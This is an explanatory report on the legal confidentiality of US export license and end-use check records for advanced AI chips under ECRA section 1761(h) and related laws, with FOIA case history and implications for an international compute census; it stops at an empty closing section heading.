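# Confidentiality of US export license data and the limits on sharing it

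## What license and end-use check records contain, and who might want them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include advanced AI chips. A company that wants to send such chips to certain countries or customers must first tell BIS who will receive them, how many, at what price and for what purpose. US officials later visit some recipients to check whether the goods are there. The resulting records are probably among the best evidence any government has of where AI chips go after they leave the United States. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the confidentiality provision, keeps most of these records from the public and sets different terms for sharing them with Congress, other federal agencies and foreign recipients.

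That secrecy matters for an idea in AI governance called a compute census, in which several states would agree to count advanced AI chips and record who holds them and where they are. American companies design most of these chips, so a census without American data would have a large gap. Whether US law would let the government contribute data depends partly on what the records contain and who would receive them.

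### When an AI chip export needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under ECRA. It is small for this job, with 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. In calendar year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 license applications for all types of goods, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025.

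Whether a chip needs a license depends on its type, its destination, the customer and the use. BIS assigns controlled items an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Exporters need a license to send these items to Macau, to China or any other country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR), or to countries in groups D:1 and D:4. They also need one to send them anywhere else if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's Entity List adds license requirements for the specific foreign parties named on it.

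License applications to export advanced chips to China used to face almost certain refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

Two large sets of chips leave no license record: those that stay in the United States and most of those that go to countries outside the listed groups, such as Germany or Japan. License files could therefore never provide a full count of chips worldwide, or even of American chips.

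### What a license record holds

A license record consists of the application, the decision on it, and the license with its conditions. BIS's instructions for the application form appear in the eCFR's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748*, the eCFR being the government's online text of federal regulations. The fields that matter most for counting chips are these:

| Field | What the applicant enters |
|---|---|
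| Applicant | Name, street address, employer identification number |
| Purchaser | Name and street address, if someone other than the final recipient is buying |
| Intermediate consignee | Every party that handles the goods on the way |
| Ultimate consignee | The party abroad that will actually receive the item; a bank or freight forwarder does not qualify |
| End user | Each party that will use the item, if different from the ultimate consignee |
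| Specific end use | A detailed description; BIS rejects vague answers such as "research" |
| Item | Classification number, model number, manufacturer, technical description |
| Quantity and value | Number of units, fair market price per unit, total value in dollars |

The license application is already close to a census form, but its data can mislead in a few ways. The addresses belong to companies, whose offices may be far from the buildings where their servers run. The end-use description may name the data center, but the general instructions do not require it. Adding up the quantities would also overstate the number of chips, because the same chips can appear in more than one application. An applicant can resubmit a form that BIS returned without action, an exporter who wants to change a license in certain ways must apply for a replacement, and a holder abroad who wants to send the chips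 to another country files a reexport application. Each of these files refers to the earlier one, so an official with access to the whole set can remove the duplicates, but an outsider with only a list of totals can't.

Applications under the January 2026 policy for China and Macau contain much more. The exporter must report how many units of the same product it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, and certify that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of that product's US volume. It must give the chip's performance figures, describe how the recipient will screen its own customers, and arrange for an independent American laboratory to test a sample before export. It must also list remote end users, who log in from elsewhere, if they or their parent companies are located in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, so BIS learns about these users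 as well as the chips' owners.

The licensing decision adds an official judgment to the applicant's claims. Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* and the licensing section that follows it, other federal agencies help consider applications, and Commerce must tell an applicant why it denied a license. An approval can come with conditions, which may limit what the recipient does with the goods. A denial records that someone wanted chips and did not get a license for them. This is useful to an investigator, but it misleads anyone who treats a count of applications as a count of chips.

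### End-use checks

The applicant supplies all the information in a license application. BIS tests some of it through end-use checks, which are visits to the foreign parties in an export. Before shipment, a pre-license check establishes whether the recipient is a genuine business. After delivery, an official conducting a post-shipment verification looks for the goods and asks how the recipient is using them.

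The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which concerns diversion to Russia and Belarus, describes how end-use checks work. A specialist at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) searches shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky transactions and proposes a check. Once a supervisor approves it, the specialist notifies the foreign government or the company, and staff arrange the visit through the US embassy. A host government can therefore learn that a particular firm interests US officials before the visit takes place. An export control officer, usually one stationed abroad, or a visiting BIS agent makes the visit, gathers evidence, writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The BIS supervisor decides the final rating.

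Officers give each check one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the end user complies fully with the license and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or could not be found. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

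A complete file contains the trip report, the license and its conditions, shipping papers, invoices or contracts, and photographs. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that BIS's case-management system lacked shipping or other supporting records for 111 of them (71%). Specialists later produced additional documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they found nothing, not even the trip report. Anyone using these files as the verified part of a census would likely need to fill in missing records first.

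BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its annual report. Of these, 54 were pre-license checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the total. Coverage is thin in China and Hong Kong, where it matters most for AI chips. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 174 post-shipment verifications there in fiscal 2024 and nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one verification per 10,000 exports. Those exports include goods of all kinds, so the rate for AI chips may be quite different. Of the 642 verifications recorded for 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open at the time of the audit, and for 23 of those nobody had made the visit. Even when a verification is completed with a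 favorable result, it is evidence only about conditions on the day of the visit.

### Permission and shipment

License records differ from electronic export information, the shipment-level data that exporters file with the government through the Automated Export System. BIS treats the two as separate collections in the paperwork for its January rule, and a different law, the census statute, protects the shipment data.

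A license record shows what BIS has allowed an exporter to ship, but the exporter may ship only some of the approved chips, or none. A shipment filing records goods that left the country. Exporters file for many goods that need no license, so the filings also cover chips bound for countries for which there are no license records. Shipment data are therefore the better starting point for counting chips abroad, while license files have better information on the chips' intended use and on who owns or backs the buyer. BIS's specialists use both to choose targets for end-use checks.

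Neither collection tracks a chip after it arrives. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia. If the charge is right, the export paperwork presumably listed the wrong country and end user for those servers, and a census based on it would have contained the same errors.

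### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will soon hold more of these records because its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule extends the license requirement for advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to carry a high risk of diversion. Chips bound for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in those five countries if BIS receives certain reports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file these reports. A Malaysian company's new data center will therefore appear in license applications, while a nearby data center owned by an American cloud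 company will appear in reports. Counting chips by holder would require both, and the reports may not have the same legal protection as the applications, depending on the wording of section 1761(h).

The rule also covers remote use of chips. BIS had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing power over a network fell outside the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips in a third country even if it would have needed a license to import them. Now an exporter needs a license, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means above 12 million in total processing performance, a measure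 that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. That is roughly 570 chips at 21,000 each, the ceiling in the January policy for China. BIS combines the totals of data centers that operate as a linked whole. Data centers that already sell at this scale to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

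BIS is taking comments until January 2027 and may still change the terms. The same rule formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, so the license files would have been much closer to a global register if it had survived.

### What a census would ask for

Four choices determine how much of this material a compute census would need. States could exchange totals, such as the number of H200s in Malaysia, or a list of holders. Totals reveal less, but if two governments count the same server, only a list will expose the duplicate. Participants could keep the results confidential or publish them. Membership could be limited to allies or include rivals, and officials willing to tell Japan the location of a data center in Singapore may be reluctant to tell China. The count could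 happen once or continue. A continuing census would need new data whenever chips break or change hands, but a license record is created only when someone applies. Existing census proposals already assume answers to these questions.

Five kinds of recipient might want the data, with or without a census. The public, chiefly journalists and researchers, wants to know where the chips go. Congress wants to judge how BIS uses its powers, and chip license data became public through Congress in November 2026. Other US agencies already help decide applications and have their own uses for the data. Allied governments could use it to look for smuggling through their ports. An international body, if states created one, would need it to run the census. Permission to share a file with one recipient does not extend to the others.

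### Why exporters and officials want secrecy

Exporters worry that competitors could use the records. A rival chipmaker that obtained Nvidia's license applications would learn its customers' names and addresses, how many units each had ordered and the price per unit. Under the January policy, it would also learn how many units of the same product Nvidia had sold in the United States. Buyers also have reason to want the records kept confidential, because the end-use field describes what they intend to build.

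Some exporters also fear that attention to their license applications will slow them down. In 2025 Congress amended ECRA to require yearly reports to its committees on licensing for listed entities and on end-use checks (Akin, *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress*, 2025). Racco, a lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), predicted longer processing times for the applications covered by those reports. BIS's overall average processing time rose only from 60 days in 2024 to 62 in 2025, but that figure includes too many unrelated applications to test the prediction.

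Officials worry more about exposing investigations and sources. Specialists choose some end-use checks based on intelligence reports, so a list of the companies they visited could help identify who supplied the intelligence. A bad result can put a company on an internal watch list or lead to an investigation, and a company that learned of either could start buying under another name. At BIS's request, the inspector general redacted parts of the China audit as enforcement-sensitive. The published text shows that the 23 checks that were never made involved goods worth $1,750,091, but the categories of goods are redacted.

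These are much weaker reasons to withhold a national total, which names no customer, price or source. But a total can still reveal details about individual companies if it covers only a few applications or if one company accounts for most of it. BIS expected its January change of policy on China to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, and where one company runs most of a country's large data centers, the national total is close to that company's inventory.

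## The wording of the confidentiality rule

The confidentiality rule is in section 1761(h)(1) of ECRA, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section for the act. It consists of one long sentence and an attached list, about 160 words in all. Paragraph (A) states the rule, and paragraph (B) lists the information it covers.

### The sentence, clause by clause

Paragraph (A) begins by allowing BIS to withhold information it obtained under ECRA only "to the extent permitted by statute". For most government records, that statute is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone the right to request records from a federal agency and lists nine exemptions under which the agency may refuse.

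The exception that follows is much broader than the rule. BIS must withhold everything on the paragraph (B) list from "public disclosure", so an official can't publish a list of chip buyers even if they consider it harmless. Congress wrote "disclosure" in the first part of the sentence and "public disclosure" in the second, which suggests that BIS must keep the information only from the public. It is less clear whether BIS must also keep it from foreign governments, because section 1761(h) does not mention them.

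In the next clause, Congress wrote awkwardly that the listed information "shall not be subject to disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5". That section is FOIA Exemption 3, which lets an agency withhold records that another statute protects. The duty to disclose is in a different part of FOIA, so the clause, read literally, forbids a kind of disclosure that never happens. Congress almost certainly meant that Exemption 3 applies to the listed information. The drafters probably included the citation because, since 2009, FOIA has required a new secrecy statute to cite section 552(b)(3) specifically before an agency can rely on that statute under Exemption 3.

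The sentence ends with its only exception, which allows BIS to release listed information if the Secretary determines that release is in the national interest.

The confidentiality rule does not bind the exporter, because only someone who holds information on another's behalf can "withhold" it. Nvidia could publish its own license applications, subject to its contracts with customers. But the rule has no exception for consent, so even if Nvidia told BIS that it did not mind publication, BIS would still need the Secretary's determination before publishing anything itself. Section 1761(h) would therefore apply to a census that drew on BIS's files, but not to one that collected data directly from chip companies.

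### What the list covers

Paragraph (B) covers information "submitted or obtained" in connection with license applications, recordkeeping or reporting requirements, enforcement activities, and "other operations" under the act. Its five examples include license applications and licenses, "license determinations", which cover denials, and requests to classify a product. BIS must therefore also keep confidential a company's request to find out whether an unreleased chip falls under 3A090.

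The rule covers end-use checks, although they are not among its five examples. The same section of the act lists prelicense inspections and post-shipment verifications among BIS's enforcement powers, so a trip report is information from an enforcement activity even if the officer found nothing wrong and no investigation followed.

The words "reporting requirement" also cover the reports on American-owned data centers under the November 2026 rule, so those reports have the same protection as license applications.

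The fifth example bears most directly on a census. It covers information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement, treaty, or other obligation". A compute census agreed between states would presumably qualify. If Japan sent BIS its own chip figures under the agreement, BIS would have to keep them from the American public. "Furnished" is less clear. It could refer to data that companies give BIS because a treaty requires it, or to data that the United States gives its treaty partners. On the second reading, Congress expected the government to share export control data under international agreements and wanted the data kept from the public afterwards, but that expectation would not itself authorize the sharing.

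The phrase "other operations under this subchapter" is so broad that it seems to cover everything BIS obtains under ECRA. That reading leaves the opening clause about openness with almost no effect. Judges tend to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, so they could limit "other operations" to activities that resemble licensing, reporting or enforcement. This limit would make little difference for chip data, because the records needed for a census all fall into the categories that Congress named.

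### What Congress changed in 2018

Congress took most of this sentence from section 12(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1979. The older text, in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section for that act, protected information obtained for or "concerning" license applications. Other information that Commerce obtained after June 30, 1980 was open unless another statute protected it.

Congress chose that narrow scope deliberately. An earlier version, from 1969, covered "information obtained" under the act in general. In 1978 the D.C. Circuit held that this wording was too broad for Exemption 3, as its later decision in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003) recounts. In response, a Senate committee wanted to exempt everything, while the House committee wanted to protect only certain types of information. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information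 Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981), a legal opinion on whether Commerce could share export data with other agencies, traces the compromise. Congress kept the broad protection for information that Commerce obtained up to June 30, 1980, and after that date protected only licensing information. Senator Hatch, who introduced the amendment in the Senate, said that the cutoff date would give exporters almost a year to prepare. He left license applications secret because exporters worried most about competitors seeing them, and because they contained sensitive national security information.

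In 2018 Congress largely undid the compromise.

| | 1979 act, section 12(c)(1) | ECRA, section 1761(h)(1) |
|---|---|---|
| License applications | Secret | Secret |
| Requests to classify a product | Secret only if they concerned a license application | Secret |
| Company reports where no license is needed | Open unless another law protected them | Secret |
| End-use checks and investigations | Secret only if they concerned a license application | Secret |
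| Information tied to international agreements | No separate mention | Secret |
| Power to release | Secretary, in the national interest | Secretary, in the national interest |
| Citation of Exemption 3 | None in the section; a separate law added it in 2014 | In the section |

Congress also dropped the separate rule for records from before July 1980 and ended a long-running problem with expiry dates. The 1979 act was temporary, and by the D.C. Circuit's count it had lapsed six times by 2003, once for six years. Each time, the President kept the export rules in force by emergency order, and people disputed whether section 12(c) was still a statute. In 2014 Congress declared that the section had been in effect since August 2001 and counted under Exemption 3, but only for the next four years. ECRA, which has no expiry date, became law in August 2018, four months before that declaration would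 have expired.

BIS has not updated its regulations to match the current statute. Section 748.1(c) of the EAR, in BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, still cites section 12(c), which Congress repealed in 2018. The EAR section covers only information about license applications, and it lets either the Secretary or the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, approve a release. Administrative Order One, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative Orders*, covers license applications and "related information" and names only the Secretary. Neither contains the words "national interest". An exporter who read only the EAR would conclude that the law protects less than it does. The reports and end-use checks missing from the EAR text are still confidential, because BIS can't narrow a statute by leaving its regulations out of date.

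### The national-interest determination

The U.S. Code defines the Secretary in ECRA as the Secretary of Commerce. Section 1761(h) sets no procedure for the determination. The Secretary does not have to hold a hearing, publish reasons, consult other departments or warn a company before releasing its data. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify companies before releasing confidential commercial information in response to a FOIA request, but that requirement does not cover releases the Secretary makes without a request.

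A company would also struggle to stop a release in court. Companies trying to stop an agency from publishing their data normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The section after the confidentiality rule exempts functions under ECRA from most of that act, including its chapter on judicial review, but not from FOIA. An exporter would therefore need another ground to sue, such as a constitutional claim.

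A 1981 Department of Justice opinion concluded that, under the 1979 act, the Secretary may make this determination for a whole class of information rather than file by file, and that the President can direct the Secretary to make it. President Carter had done so to let law enforcement and intelligence agencies receive export data routinely. Because Congress kept the wording in 2018, both points probably still hold. If so, the Secretary could publish the number and location of licensed AI chips by making a single determination that covers every license.

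ECRA's statement of policy commits the United States to joining multilateral agreements on export controls and meeting its obligations under them. A Secretary could argue that a census would serve those aims, but exporters would surely reply that the same statement also stresses protecting American technological leadership.

Known uses for publication are rare, and the nearest case concerns Iraq. On March 11, 1991, shortly after the Gulf War, the Commerce Department released a list of the licenses it had approved for exports to Iraq from 1985 to 1990. The list included the equipment, date, value, Iraqi buyer and claimed end use, according to *Licensing Mass Destruction*, an analysis by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the spread of weapons. It covered 771 approved cases worth $1.5 billion, but the New York Times (1991) reported that only about $500 million worth of the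 goods had shipped.

Commerce withheld the exporters' names, and a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the 1979 act barred the department from naming license applicants. That explanation is odd, because section 12(c) gave the same protection to the buyer's name and the end use, which Commerce released. The legal ground for the release remains unclear. The Secretary may have judged it in the national interest to release some fields and not others, or Commerce may have relied on Congress's separate rights to the data, since the list also went to Congress. Commerce had also removed an internal comment that one radar buyer was "involved in military matters", and its inspector general opened an investigation into whether officials had altered the documents. Still, apart from quantities and exact locations, the Iraq list was close to what a census of holders would require, and the department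 published it within weeks of a war that made it newsworthy.

Officials can make the same judgment when they refuse a request. When a man named Lessner asked for the names of license holders, the department's General Counsel replied that an Under Secretary had found disclosure contrary to the public interest, according to the 1987 appeals ruling in his case, available on Justia. The General Counsel explained that Commerce had promised confidentiality and that the names, combined with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts. The decision came from below the Secretary, but withholding the names required no special authority because the statute already barred their release. An Under Secretary's power to approve a release, which the EAR also provides for, is more doubtful because ECRA mentions only the Secretary, though heads of departments commonly delegate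 such powers.

### Other laws that protect the same facts

A determination under section 1761(h) would not necessarily free the data, because other secrecy laws may cover the same facts.

The Trade Secrets Act is the most important of them. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose certain business information "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". The protected subjects include trade secrets, a company's operations, and the amount or source of its income and expenditures. The number of chips a company bought and what it paid would almost certainly qualify. Unlike section 1761(h), the act is not limited to public disclosure, so an employee who passed a file to one outsider could also break it. In 1981, the penalties were a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both, along with dismissal.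 Congress has since replaced the $1,000 maximum with the general scale of federal fines.

Section 1761(h) has no penalty of its own for an official who leaks confidential information. ECRA's general penalties are aimed at illegal exports, so a prosecutor would most likely turn to the Trade Secrets Act.

The Trade Secrets Act's exception for disclosures "authorized by law" is broad. The Department of Justice found that the authorizing law need not mention the particular disclosure. Subpoenas qualify, as do requests from congressional committees acting within their jurisdiction. Regulations qualify if the statute behind them includes the power to waive confidentiality. A national-interest determination by the Secretary also qualifies. It lifts the bar in section 1761(h) and protects the employees who carry out the release from prosecution under the Act.

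Electronic export information has its own rule, in section 301(g) of the census title. The U.S. Code (2017) exempts these filings from public disclosure "wherever located", so a copy in BIS's files is as secret as the original. The Secretary of Commerce can lift this bar too, after determining that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, the Secretary must treat confidentiality and national security as important elements of the national interest, may delegate the decision, and may attach safeguards that limit who sees the data. Anyone who then passes the data on without permission, and any federal employee or contractor who discloses a filing without authority, faces civil penalties.

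The regulation also bars companies from giving their official filings to foreign governments, but it does not protect most of the facts in those filings. After several foreign governments asked for copies, the Census Bureau told exporters in *Disclosure of Electronic Export Information (EEI) to Foreign Entities and Foreign Governments* (2022) that they could provide an invoice or a commercial loading document instead. An invoice normally lists the buyer, product, quantity and price.

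Two other laws are stricter but have less to do with chips. Section 9 of the census title protects what companies tell the Census Bureau in its statistical surveys, and section 6103 of the tax code protects tax returns and information derived from them. Congress mentioned both in section 1761(h) so that agencies would not treat ECRA as permission to share such data. The Commerce Secretary can't waive either by finding that publication serves the national interest. Willful disclosure of tax return information is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Neither law covers facts that a company separately puts on a license application, even if the same facts also appear in a survey answer or a tax return.

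Classification is different because it rests mainly on a presidential order. Officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. They do not normally classify what a chip company writes about its own sale, but they would classify the intelligence report that led to an end-use check. They may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something that the separate facts do not, as a map of every large AI data center might well do. Leaking classified information can bring up to ten years in prison under the espionage laws.

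### One license under each law

Suppose Larch, an American chip company, gets a license to sell 10,000 chips at $30,000 each to Straits Compute, a Malaysian company with a data center in Johor. Both companies are invented. The license forbids resale. Larch ships 8,000 of the chips and files electronic export information for them. An intelligence report then raises doubts about the buyer, so an export control officer visits the data center and counts 7,900 chips. At the end of the year, Larch reports its income from the sale on its tax return.

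| Fact | Section 1761(h) | Trade Secrets Act | Section 301(g), export filings | Tax secrecy | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's name and address | Yes | Probably | Yes, in the filing | No | No |
| 10,000 chips approved, at $30,000 each | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| What the data center is for | Yes | Probably | No | No | No |
| Ban on resale | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| 8,000 chips shipped | Once BIS has it in a case file | Yes | Yes, in the filing | No | No |
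| 7,900 chips found in Johor | Yes | Probably | No | No | Possibly |
| Intelligence report on the buyer | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | Yes |
| Larch's income, as on its tax return | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Total chips licensed for Malaysia | Unclear | Only if it exposes one company | No | No | Possibly |

A census would need the first two facts and the number shipped, and ideally the officer's count. The Commerce Secretary could release all of them with two determinations, one under section 1761(h) and one under section 301(g), unless someone had classified the count. The Secretary could not release the tax return or the intelligence report, but a census could do without them. Legally, publishing Larch's sale therefore depends mainly on whether the Secretary is willing to make the two determinations.

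### Questions the wording leaves open

The total for Malaysia is the hardest entry in the table to classify. BIS obtained the 10,000 from Larch, but its own staff calculated the national total, so on one reading the total is not information BIS "obtained" and falls outside paragraph (B). But Congress also included information "pertaining" to license determinations, and a sum of licensed chips surely pertains to them. Past practice and the legislative history both favor disclosure. When the Wisconsin Project asked for license records on five countries in 1999, Commerce gave it aggregate data and withheld the details, and the members of Congress who defended secrecy in 1979 talked about competitors learning customers' names and prices. However, Commerce acted under the narrower wording of the 1979 act, and if Larch were the only company with a license for Malaysia, the total would be Larch's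 own figure.

It is also uncertain whether the Secretary can release data to a limited audience. The regulation on export filings provides for this, while section 1761(h) refers only to "release". The Department of Justice reasoned in 1981 that the power to publish information includes the lesser power to give it to a few recipients, which would be a very useful principle for a confidential census. But the recipients in that opinion were American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A foreign government, by contrast, may own or subsidize a competitor of the company whose data it receives, and American penalties for disclosure are hard to enforce against its officials.

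## Court rulings on public access

Judges have addressed the confidentiality of export licenses mostly in FOIA lawsuits over records that the Commerce Department refused to release. Commerce has usually won, even though requesters don't need to give a reason for wanting the records, the agency has to prove that an exemption applies, and judges are supposed to read exemptions narrowly.

### The names of license holders

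On March 5, 1985, Richard Lessner asked Commerce for a list of only the names of American companies and individuals licensed to export to the Soviet Union. He said he was not asking for the shipping declarations that exporters filed separately. Commerce refused, and Lessner sued but lost in the district court and on appeal.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Richard Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987), the judges first considered whether section 12(c), the confidentiality provision of the 1979 act, qualified under Exemption 3. Lessner argued that the phrase "national interest" and the word "concerning" were so vague that officials rather than Congress were deciding what to keep secret. The judges replied that Congress had made secrecy the default and given officials only a limited power to make exceptions. Courts had already accepted similar wording for tax returns, visa records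 and patent applications. The judges also thought the protected class was narrow, because Commerce collected plenty of other data under the act, such as companies' reports of foreign customers asking them to join a boycott.

Lessner also argued that section 12(c) mentioned license applications but not licenses. The judges rejected this argument because everyone who holds a license first applied for one. They found support in the House's rejection of a 1979 proposal to open historical license records after six months. The proposal would have revealed the destination, type of goods, quantity and end use, but even its sponsor wanted to keep names and prices secret. This history weakens the case for releasing chip licenses with the company names blacked out, because Congress considered nearly the same thing and chose a stricter rule.

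The judges concluded that Congress mainly wanted to stop competitors from combining a name with other published facts. Congress could have left exporters to rely on the FOIA exemption for confidential business information, but then courts would have had to decide separately how sensitive each item was. Under the stricter rule, BIS does not have to show that releasing a particular buyer's name would hurt Nvidia. A federal district court in Washington followed *Lessner* in *Durnan v. United States Department of Commerce* (1991) and protected every document that a company had supplied in connection with its application.

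Part of the reasoning in *Lessner* applies poorly to ECRA. The judges accepted section 12(c) partly because it was narrow, whereas section 1761(h) also covers company reports, enforcement files and "other operations". The more broadly BIS reads that phrase, the more section 1761(h) resembles the 1969 wording that the D.C. Circuit rejected in 1978. Congress cited Exemption 3 in the 2018 text, but a new secrecy statute must also meet the exemption's older requirements.

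### Secrecy under an expired law

The Wisconsin Project sent Commerce a much larger request on July 27, 1999. It asked for all applications since the start of 1995 to export dual-use goods to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, including those that Commerce had denied or returned. For each application it wanted the exporter, the recipient, the value, the stated end use and each reviewing agency's recommendation. A compute census would need roughly the same information, apart from the recommendations. Commerce sent totals within a month and withheld the rest.

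The 1979 act had expired in 1994, and the President was keeping the export rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Wisconsin Project argued that Exemption 3 requires a statute, and that no confidentiality statute was in force when the exporters applied or when the group made its request. Congress renewed the act in 2000 and backdated the renewal to 1994, but the group argued that this could not change the status of older records.

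Two of the three appeals judges sided with Commerce in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003). Judge Rogers called the Wisconsin Project's argument formalistic. She emphasized that Congress had recognized the danger of publishing this kind of data and had given officials a standard for deciding what to release. Every version of the export act since 1949 had contained a confidentiality provision, and when Congress passed the emergency powers act, it expected presidents to use it to continue the export rules if the export act lapsed. She read these laws together as sufficient authority for secrecy, as the Eleventh Circuit had done in 2001 in Times Publishing's case.

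Judge Randolph dissented. He agreed that section 12(c) would qualify under Exemption 3 if it were still law, but it had expired, and he argued that a president could not revive an expired statute by executive order. He added that the emergency powers act did not mention the export act or confidentiality, and that the committee report the majority relied on mentioned only regulations. His reading fits the words of Exemption 3 better, though the majority was probably right about what Congress wanted.

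BIS also cited section 12(c) when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked about exports of surveillance equipment. It disclosed that it had received 45 applications and approved 24, but withheld the applications themselves. In answer to another part of the request, it sent EFF its published regulation on communications intercepting devices. EFF appealed to the department on June 11, 2012, and then sued in California. A district judge there appears to have ruled for EFF in 2013, on much the same ground as Randolph's dissent.

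A requester today could not use the argument about expiry, since ECRA is permanent. The two disputes are still useful evidence of how Commerce treats totals. Both times, it released the totals but refused to release any applications. That practice does not bind BIS, but it would make it harder for BIS to claim that a national total is as sensitive as the files behind it.

### The YMTC files

The only case on the wider wording of 2018 concerns Yangtze Memory Technologies Corporation (YMTC), a Chinese producer of memory chips. In December 2022, BIS added YMTC and its Japanese subsidiary to the Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert goods to the listed companies Huawei and Hikvision. A listed company has few ways to learn more than the reason BIS states. Moloney (2025) criticizes the listing process for its lack of transparency, long delays and limited judicial review, and argues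 that officials should give listed companies a justification based on facts.

YMTC's law firm, Husch Blackwell, filed a FOIA request with BIS on September 27, 2023. The End-User Review Committee, made up of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and Treasury, decides whom to list. The firm believed that the committee votes on a written proposal, so it asked for the final proposals on both companies, with attachments. According to Husch Blackwell's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), BIS took almost four months to answer. It withheld all 553 pages it had found, citing section 1761(h) and the exemptions for classified information, internal deliberations and personal privacy.

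In its appeal to the department, Husch Blackwell (2024) argued that a listing proposal fit none of the five examples in section 1761(h) because, for instance, a listing is not a license or a product classification and has nothing to do with a treaty. The department had still not decided the appeal seven months later, when the firm sued. BIS then released ten pages in full and 124 in part, followed by seven more.

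Judge John D. Bates ruled in October 2025 that BIS had not justified withholding the rest (WorldECR, *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents in FOIA*, 2025). BIS had said only that the classified pages were top secret and that releasing them would cause grave damage, without explaining how. Bates also found too expansive BIS's claim that ECRA protected everything the committee received in connection with its listing work and everything "derived from or directly related to" that information.

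Bates also disagreed with the law firm's view. He held that the five examples in section 1761(h) are not exhaustive, but that other information qualifies only if someone submitted it, or BIS obtained it, in connection with a similar operation or activity. He could not tell from BIS's account whether the memoranda contained such information.

Bates noted that Congress had called for a transparent export control system in ECRA. He also relied on Congress's earlier refusal to exempt all information submitted under a previous act, as Commerce had requested. This history is weaker support than it looks. According to Rogers, a House committee rejected the request in 1977 because it thought existing law already protected anything legitimately confidential. In 2018, Congress gave Commerce much of the broad protection it had once refused.

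Bates denied both sides' motions for judgment and declined to inspect the pages privately, so BIS did not have to release anything and had another chance to justify withholding them. On April 7, 2026, after further briefing, the court ruled for the government on both exemptions, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). BIS had now described specific harms, such as revealing the targets of foreign intelligence and the priorities of export enforcement. The court also held that BIS had properly relied on section 1761(h) to invoke Exemption 3, and it rejected the firm's reading of the provision.

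The October test probably survived this reversal. A court can accept that only similar activities count and still find, given a better explanation, that work on the Entity List is similar enough to licensing or enforcement. But the October ruling no longer stands as a defeat for BIS, and the test has not yet forced BIS to release any records. The test also comes from a single district court, and other judges are free to reject it. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) cites four decisions for section 1761(h), and the three from appeals courts all interpret the 1979 act.

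FOIA normally requires an agency to release the harmless parts of a document even when it withholds the rest. In its April ruling, the court also repeated its view that, since Congress amended FOIA in 2016, this duty does not apply to records that an agency properly withholds under Exemption 3. It added that BIS had adequately reviewed the pages for releasable parts anyway.

### A chip tally made by BIS

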